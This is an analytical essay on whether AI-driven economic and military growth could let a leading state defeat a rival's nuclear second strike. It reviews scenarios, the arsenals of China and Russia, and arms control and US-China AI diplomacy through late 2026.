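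Goldstein and Salib call these measures extraordinarily dangerous because each makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. If 50 commanders could each launch on their own, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of doing so wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful launch would be about 5 per cent a year and 39 per cent over a decade. Most of the missiles would be aimed at the leader, so the leader would have a strong interest in not frightening the laggard into adopting these measures.

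The most automated retaliation systems might be vulnerable to the threat that prompted them. A dead hand is a computer system, so a country that leads in AI and has much better hackers might disable it, or set it off while trying.

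## Scenarios in which growth outpaces a rival's response

Most reasons for expecting a second strike to survive rest on the laggard having time to respond to whatever the leader builds. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that whether it has time depends on how long AI progress takes to become a military advantage and how long a threatened state takes to adapt. If the advantage arrives first, a *window of vulnerability* opens, in which the leader can defeat the laggard's second strike until the laggard restores it.

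### How a window opens and closes

Suppose the leader starts work on a way to defeat the laggard's deterrent. It needs *B* years to build the system and *T* years to test it and become confident enough to rely on it. The laggard notices the project after *N* years and then needs *R* years to restore its second strike. The number of years in which the leader could use its advantage is

$$(N + R) - (B + T)$$

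If the result is zero or less, the laggard has repaired its deterrent by the time the leader is ready, so the leader has no usable window. The table shows four cases with invented numbers, all in years.

| Leader's project | Build (*B*) | Test and decide (*T*) | Laggard notices (*N*) | Laggard restores (*R*) | Usable window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile shield at today's building speed | 10 | 2 | 1 | 5 | None |
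| Missile shield from automated factories | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| The same, but the laggard has automated factories too | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | None |
| Better analysis of data the leader already collects | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4.5 |

The leader's economy grows as fast in the third case as in the second, but the laggard can keep up. In the fourth case, the leader builds almost nothing a rival could see, so the laggard takes six years to find out and the window is the longest of the four. This advantage depends on secrecy, so it is more useful for a surprise attack than for a threat.

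In at least one period of the Cold War, part of the Soviet nuclear force was vulnerable because the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines. The submarines were noisy, and they had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy does not think this ever made a disarming strike possible, since the Soviet Union also had missiles on land. For such a strike, the leading country needs all parts of its rival's nuclear force to be vulnerable at the same time.

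*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that slow technological progress kept the Cold War from becoming more dangerous. Suppose the United States had acquired a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike before Moscow diversified its forces, and Moscow would have been strongly tempted to strike before Washington did. In reality, each component arrived gradually enough for the other side to adjust.

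A laggard can become vulnerable again after it fields a countermeasure. If the leader takes one year to defeat each countermeasure and the laggard then takes two years to field the next, the laggard is exposed two thirds of the time. If the laggard has three kinds of nuclear force, each exposed two thirds of the time independently of the others, all three are exposed together about 30 per cent of the time. The laggard can reduce its exposure further by starting each countermeasure before the previous one fails.

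### What the scenario writers expect

Four scenarios or forecasts make different assumptions about these speeds.

| | AI assumed | Time the leader needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Superintelligence, then robot factories | A lead of one to three years, perhaps only months | The leader can destroy a rival's deterrent |
| Pimpale (2026) | Automation of most routine office work and programming by the mid-2030s | Two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead | A disarming strike may become practical |
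| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | Superintelligence that automates military research | Not specified | China is probably safe, but Russia and smaller powers are not |
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) | Gradual progress, with fast progress as a serious possibility | Depends on how quickly governments adapt | Deterrence probably holds |

These scenarios are all structured judgements about what would follow from chosen assumptions about speed. Nobody has yet seen AI open a window of vulnerability in a nuclear deterrent.

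*Situational Awareness*, by Aschenbrenner, describes the most extreme scenario. Billions of automated scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Sensors would find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

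Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War works well for conventional war but badly for nuclear deterrence. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition that routed its army never confirmed destroying a single mobile Scud launcher. A country can therefore be decades ahead and still fail to destroy mobile launchers, as a disarming strike would have to. Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would produce a far larger lead than the coalition had. That may be true, but then the Gulf War is weak evidence of what such a lead could do.

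Pimpale's more modest and more detailed scenario is set between 2032 and 2038 and assumes AI progress continues at its recent pace. The leader's AI works around the clock and makes each human engineer much more productive, but it is not necessarily superintelligent. Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could attempt a disarming strike. If one of them gained a sufficient lead in 2035, it could be ready to strike between 2037 and 2040.

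Pimpale thinks such an attack would be most feasible in peacetime and without warning, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while the laggard's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response. Missile defences would intercept any surviving missiles the laggard launched.

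Pimpale's plan needs both surprise and a missile shield, but Pimpale expects the shield to take three to five years to build and admits that interceptors in orbit are difficult to disguise. A laggard that saw them going up could put more submarines to sea and send its launchers out on patrol within days, and the attack would no longer be feasible. The shortest breakout, two years, also seems to leave too little time to build the shield unless the leader starts before its lead is large enough.

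Pimpale also considers a leader that builds openly. The laggard might give in without a war once it believed that it could not retaliate. The laggard would have years to prepare countermeasures, but Pimpale expects the leader's better AI to answer each one faster than the laggard could produce the next. The forecast applies only once the lead is "sufficient", and it is hard to prove wrong because Pimpale deliberately does not specify how large a lead that is.

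### Why the target matters

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is most useful for distinguishing between the possible targets. It predicts that a nuclear deterrent would mainly buy time, so the important question is what a country can do with that time.

China has far fewer warheads than Russia and a less developed mix of forces, but the essay still concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent. China has its own AI industry, so it could automate its factories and develop new weapons while the United States was still unsure that a first strike would work. Those improvements would prolong the uncertainty, giving China time to make more. In the formula, *B* and *R* would both shrink, so a window might never open.

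Russia, by contrast, has a huge arsenal, but the time it needs to restore its deterrent would stay about the same while the leader built faster and faster. According to the essay, Russia's economy and conventional forces will probably become obsolete unless another country supplies it with chips and models. The essay gives no date, and Russia could remain dangerous long after its economy became obsolete.

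Smaller nuclear powers are even easier targets, according to the essay. They have fewer warheads, so a missile shield could stop a larger share of the warheads that survived a first strike, and most of them depend more on other countries. China, for example, has leverage over North Korea because it controls much of North Korea's coal and food trade.

States with small arsenals are vulnerable in different ways. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, so it would lose its whole deterrent if the leader could track them, while North Korea has more to fear from better surveillance on land. A small arsenal is also much safer when its owner's allies have nuclear weapons. Pimpale points out that if China attacked the United States, NATO's mutual-defence clause would commit Britain and France to respond, although nobody knows whether they would. China might therefore have to disarm three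 countries at once.

### Which delays would automation remove?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani, interviewed by Rodriguez in November 2025, expect deterrence to hold largely because the attacker's job is much harder than the defender's. A single submarine that the attacker missed might carry as many as 200 warheads, while many of the defender's countermeasures need no advanced AI, such as hanging netting over roads or making missile trucks drive faster. But Lalwani said that very fast AI progress could change that assessment, and that governments should prepare for it even if they think it unlikely. They disagree with Aschenbrenner largely about what would still slow a government down if its AI improved that fast.

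Automated industry would shorten construction more than any other delay. According to the essay, the time needed to build a missile shield is one of its main weaknesses, because even the three years that the Trump administration optimistically estimated for Golden Dome would give a rival time to add warheads or sabotage the project. Factories that could double their own number every year would weaken that objection considerably.

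AI would shorten testing less than design. Pimpale expects AI to stop speeding up research once progress depends on how fast people can run physical experiments. Suppose a new interceptor takes ten years to develop, with seven years for design and paperwork and three for flight tests. If AI did the design and paperwork instantly, the flight tests would still take three years. Robots could shorten that by building test ranges and running many trials in parallel, but the leader still could not rehearse the whole attack.

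Winter-Levy also expects military doctrine and bureaucracy to lag behind technology. An AI could write a new war plan in an afternoon, but officers would have to learn it, and officials would have to decide whether to trust it. A fully automated force might not need the training, but its government would have to hand control of a nuclear attack to machines. Governments that are slow to adopt simpler technology, such as new radios, may be slow to do that too. *Against racing to AGI* adds that very rapid AI progress makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country, including the one that built it, would have the decisive advantage.

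Leaders' caution seems the hardest delay to remove through automation. Lalwani gives the example of a president who is told that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president might not believe it, and might not act on it even if they did. Winter-Levy thinks leaders can picture nuclear war clearly but losing an AI race only vaguely, so the risk of war should weigh more heavily with them. This would also make leaders of the lagging country less willing to start a war to stop the leading one.

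Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles could reduce this caution. They would allow much smaller warheads, which might cut deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. That would make an attack easier to justify morally, but it would not protect the attacker's own cities from any submarine that survived.

Some leaders are less cautious than others, and a bold one with a flawed system might attack sooner than a careful one with a good system. These political delays protect the laggard only on average, and since one attack is enough, that gives it little security.

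### The AI lead in late 2026

The scenarios start from a large lead, but so far the measured gap between American and Chinese AI is small. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, on an AI capability index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April.

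Other measures suggest that the gap has narrowed. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found two leading Chinese models matched the hacking skills of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record.

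Percentages can make a lead look smaller than it is. Epoch AI's index for the best models has risen by about 14 points a year, so a seven-month lead is about eight points. That is only about 5 per cent of the 152 points one leading American model scored at the end of 2025.

The gap between American and Chinese models also depends on the skill. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of building website interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a test with 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of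 the target program, while the best models did so in about half the cases. Hacking is closer than website design to what an attack on nuclear command would require.

China might not keep up as well without drawing on American models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from them. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how export controls and a crackdown on such copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A nine-month gap would still be well within the range of the past few years.

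A constant seven-month lead would probably be too short for Pimpale's scenario. If the leader needed two to five years to build its weapons, then after seven months the laggard would have AI as good as the leader had when it started building. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the leader may have to be many steps ahead, because no single improvement in AI is sure to be decisive. It also notes that companies cannot yet stop a determined government from stealing their models.

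If AI sped up research tenfold, a seven-month lead would bring nearly six years' worth of progress at today's pace. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough. But the laggard's AI would still catch up after seven calendar months, and the leader would have to turn its discoveries into working hardware in that time.

Russia may also be less isolated than it is in these scenarios. Pimpale expects Russia to rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and expects those models to be several years behind the frontier by the 2030s. By Epoch AI's measure, the best of them have been only about four months behind in 2026. Russia would still need enough chips to run them at scale and would have to trust foreign software with military work. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that ordinary tests may miss security problems in Chinese models.

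### Has the lead reached the economy?

How much AI has sped up research is less clear. Since September 2024, the best models' scores on Epoch AI's index have risen in a roughly straight line, at more than twice the rate of models without step-by-step reasoning. One might expect the line to bend upwards if AI were making its own development much faster every year, but a straight line does not rule out a large effect, because the index measures test performance rather than the pace of discovery.

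AI has gained some abilities earlier than Pimpale expected. Pimpale expected that in the early 2030s AI would complete software tasks lasting several days. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But neither programming nor mathematics requires a factory, and AI is much further behind at physical work. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), which summarises Stanford University's AI Index, reports that robots succeeded at only 12 per cent of real-world tasks.

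The same summary reports productivity gains of 14 to 50 per cent. Those must apply to particular jobs or firms, because no large economy has become that much more productive. Nor is any growing at close to 30 per cent a year. The United States attracts far more private investment in AI than China, which leads in robots and has the larger industrial base. If growth did accelerate, the country with the better models might not produce the most.

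Military production is harder to judge because much of it is secret, but the published timetables for large projects such as Golden Dome and the Columbia-class submarine are still about a decade. These scenarios require building times to fall to a fraction of that. So far, American AI is months ahead of China's, and neither country has a growth lead that would let it outbuild the other's deterrent.

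## What nuclear states are doing now

Governments know things about their own deterrents that outside analysts do not, such as how often a rival has followed one of their submarines. So what they choose to build is some evidence of how long they expect those deterrents to last. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to an AI-driven growth lead, because no country has one yet.

All nine nuclear states improved their arsenals in 2025. Kristensen and Korda list several reasons, including ageing weapons, corporate lobbying and the lack of treaties. They think the most important may be that every nuclear state wants a second strike secure enough to offset its rivals' better weapons and defences. These governments seem to believe that a deterrent weakens unless they keep working on it, but also that this work is effective.

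| State | What it is building | When it committed itself | What this most plausibly answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 290 in 2019, and some 320 new missile silos | 2015–16 | American missile defences and accurate weapons |
| Russia | The Poseidon torpedo and the Burevestnik cruise missile | By 2018 | American missile defences |
| North Korea | About 60 warheads, with enough material for at least 90 in total | Kim Jong Un promised "exponential" growth around the start of 2023 | Much stronger American and South Korean forces |
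| Britain | A ceiling of 260 warheads, up from 225 | 2021 | Russian missile defences, according to its defence secretary at the time |

AI-driven growth is an unlikely cause of these programmes. China, Russia and Britain made their choices before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Kim made his promise only about a month later. A government could still have sped up an older programme because of AI, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

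### China's larger force

In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) draws on Chinese-language sources to argue that China is expanding its nuclear force to meet a standard it has long used, which is being able to strike back at its main adversary. In the 1980s that adversary was the Soviet Union. Once Chinese leaders judged that they could strike back at Soviet cities, they stopped expanding the force and stopped making material for warheads, although they could do almost nothing to the United States. After 2011 they came to see the United States as the main adversary, and they feared that American weapons and missile defences could together defeat such a small force. Some American officials instead think China wants parity with the United States, or a force for coercing its neighbours.

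A government that wanted parity for its own sake would probably not have stopped in the 1980s. Kristensen and Korda report that China also does not seem to have put multiple warheads on the missiles in its three large silo fields, though it has had the technology for decades. That would be an odd choice if China were racing to match American numbers. But China could add the warheads later, and a larger force might help it coerce its neighbours whatever its original purpose.

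In a November 2025 white paper, China promised to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires. If Zhang is right, that minimum rises whenever American defences improve, so the promise sets no fixed limit.

The US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach 1,000 by the end of that year, China would have to add about 76 a year, and SIPRI estimates that it added about 20 in 2025. These counts are rough. In July, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) put the arsenal at about 600. The gap between that figure and SIPRI's estimate, which has the same lead authors, is about as large as China's estimated growth in 2025.

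An empty silo can still help China if an attacker can't tell it is empty. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of the 320 silos would need 640 warheads, about two fifths of the deployed long-range warheads that New START allowed the United States. In December 2025 the Defense Department said more than 100 silos were loaded, while defence-industry.eu's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* gives the number as "hundreds".

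China is also building an early-warning system that would let it launch its silo missiles before an attack landed, though this would make its deterrent more vulnerable to AI-assisted hacking. Zhang considers submarines a weak point in China's nuclear force. In July 2026 China fired a submarine-launched missile, apparently a JL-2, more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. From waters near China, a missile with that range could reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the rest of the United States. The Pentagon thinks China's submarines now carry a longer-range missile instead.

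### Russia's insurance against a shield

When Vladimir Putin presented Poseidon and Burevestnik in March 2018, he called Russia's new weapons a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Burevestnik's nuclear engine would in principle let it fly around the areas that American defences watch. In October 2025 Russia said it had tested both weapons, and that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, roughly the speed of an airliner. The missile had failed catastrophically several times before, and Kristensen and Korda think it is probably still several years from service.

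Russia doesn't need either weapon today, because no existing defence could stop more than a small part of its ordinary missile force. They make more sense as insurance against a missile shield that the United States might build later. Russia has funded both weapons for at least a decade, so its government apparently takes the possibility of a working shield seriously. Prestige may also be part of the explanation, since Putin unveiled the weapons less than three weeks before a presidential election.

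Russia has been slow to field its countermeasures. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and Burevestnik is still not in service. The Sarmat, a heavy missile meant to replace a Soviet one, is more than eight years late and has failed in most of its test launches. Kristensen and Korda attribute the delays to sanctions, poor work by Russian industry and the demands of the war in Ukraine. Russia might have moved faster if it had felt in immediate danger, but it would have very little time to respond if a leading country could build a missile shield in two or three years. China, by contrast, has built its 320 silos since 2020. This difference fits the LessWrong essay's prediction that China could keep up with a fast-growing rival and Russia could not.

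The next US land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost, so the current Minuteman III will stay in service until at least 2050. Washington evidently expects silo-based missiles to be useful in mid-century, though its decision to keep them may owe as much to habit and politics as to any forecast.

North Korea has also prepared for its opponents' missile defences by testing medium-range missiles that manoeuvre to avoid interceptors. Those opponents already have hundreds of times its economic output, so its fears can be explained without AI.

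### How Moscow and Beijing see Golden Dome

In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called Golden Dome deeply destabilising. Later that month China's foreign ministry urged Washington to abandon the project. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was milder. He called it a sovereign matter for the United States and said it would make new talks on strategic stability necessary. Russia has about seven times as many warheads as China, so it has less to fear from an imperfect shield, and it also wanted better relations with President Trump.

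These complaints don't prove that either government expects Golden Dome to work. A state that opposes a rival's weapon has an incentive to exaggerate the danger, and the Congressional Budget Office thinks that both countries could already overwhelm a shield of this kind. Eliason and Lynch, in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons, Arms Control, and a New Paradigm*, argue that the attempt to build one could still put both countries' second strikes at risk for a time, and that the result will be either a costly arms race or new arms control. They think Russia also cares about keeping its status as America's nuclear equal.

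Both countries also worry about accurate conventional weapons, because a country could use them against nuclear forces without being the first to use nuclear weapons. In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, written for the state outlet Sputnik, Blinova (2026) quotes Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst and magazine editor who is not an official. He raises the possibility that the United States will put such weapons in space.

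### After New START

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than half a century, according to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026).

The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a while, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, describe a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When those six months ended in August, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all. Peskov said in September that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp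 (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

A government that expects its rival to outgrow it has good reason to agree on limits early. Russia's offer is consistent with this, but Russia is also paying for a long war, which is a simpler reason to avoid an arms race. China has consistently refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. It also has less reason to accept limits now if it thinks its second strike is not yet secure.

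On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher notes that in 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to resume nuclear testing on an equal basis with Russia and China.

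### Does AI worry them?

Putin told students in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Six months later he presented Russia's new nuclear weapons as an answer to missile defence. He evidently thought AI was important to national power, but he did not give it as the reason for those weapons.

Governments have also considered how AI affects a state's control of its own nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. Kristensen and Korda say AI already contributes to many such systems, probably in maintenance, training and routine monitoring rather than in targeting or launch decisions. A country threatened by a rival's growth lead would worry instead that the rival might use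 AI to find or intercept its weapons.

Counting official statements would not show how seriously governments take that second worry, because a state that thought AI was making its submarines visible would not want to tell its enemies. Its actions might not reveal the fear either, because extra warheads, decoys and missiles that avoid defences would help against both AI-designed weapons and existing ones.

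### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese announcement uses "AI" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither government's description of the dialogue or the channel mentions nuclear weapons.

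Shortly before the summit, a group of American and Chinese security experts suggested a use for such a channel. They warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the American or Chinese government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). The incident channel could help them decide, if officials on both sides trusted it enough to believe a denial.

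After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

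Taken literally, the understanding would cover nuclear launches. It would not limit AI that tracked submarines or designed cheaper interceptors, because a human could still order the attack. Russia is also outside the bilateral AI dialogue and would take part only in the promised talks on nuclear risk, which have no date or agenda.

### When a government is wrong about the danger

Karl Mueller argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. If he is right, a mistaken fear of a disarming strike can be as dangerous as a justified one.

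Suppose the lagging country's government believes there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival will soon be able to disarm it, which would mean a loss of 1,000 units. Bombing the rival's data centres now would remove that danger but carry a 20 per cent risk of a nuclear war, in which it would also lose 1,000. Attacking looks better, with an expected loss of 200 instead of 300. If the true chance is only 1 per cent, waiting would have an expected loss of 10, but the government attacks because it believes the chance is 30 per cent.

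Mueller thinks such an attack is unlikely. Leaders seldom take large risks knowingly, and China might prefer to let the United States develop AI first and then copy it. But leaders who thought they were about to lose everything might take the risk, as Japan's did in 1941.

Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what its AI could do in war, but notes that AI companies influence expectations more than the American government does and have good financial reasons to raise them. Trump's promise that Golden Dome will stop nearly every missile creates a similar problem, because a cautious planner in Beijing may feel obliged to prepare for a defense that effective, even though physicists can dismiss the claim.

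For years the Soviet Union worried too little about its noisy submarines. In the early 1980s it made the opposite mistake, when its intelligence services began Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs of a surprise American attack that nobody was planning. According to a 1990 American intelligence review, released in 2015, the KGB also used a computer model to compare the two countries' strength and detect whether the Soviet Union was falling dangerously far behind. In the future, a country that is behind might ask its AI advisers whether the gap has become dangerous, and they would have to answer without information about what the leader's secret projects had achieved.
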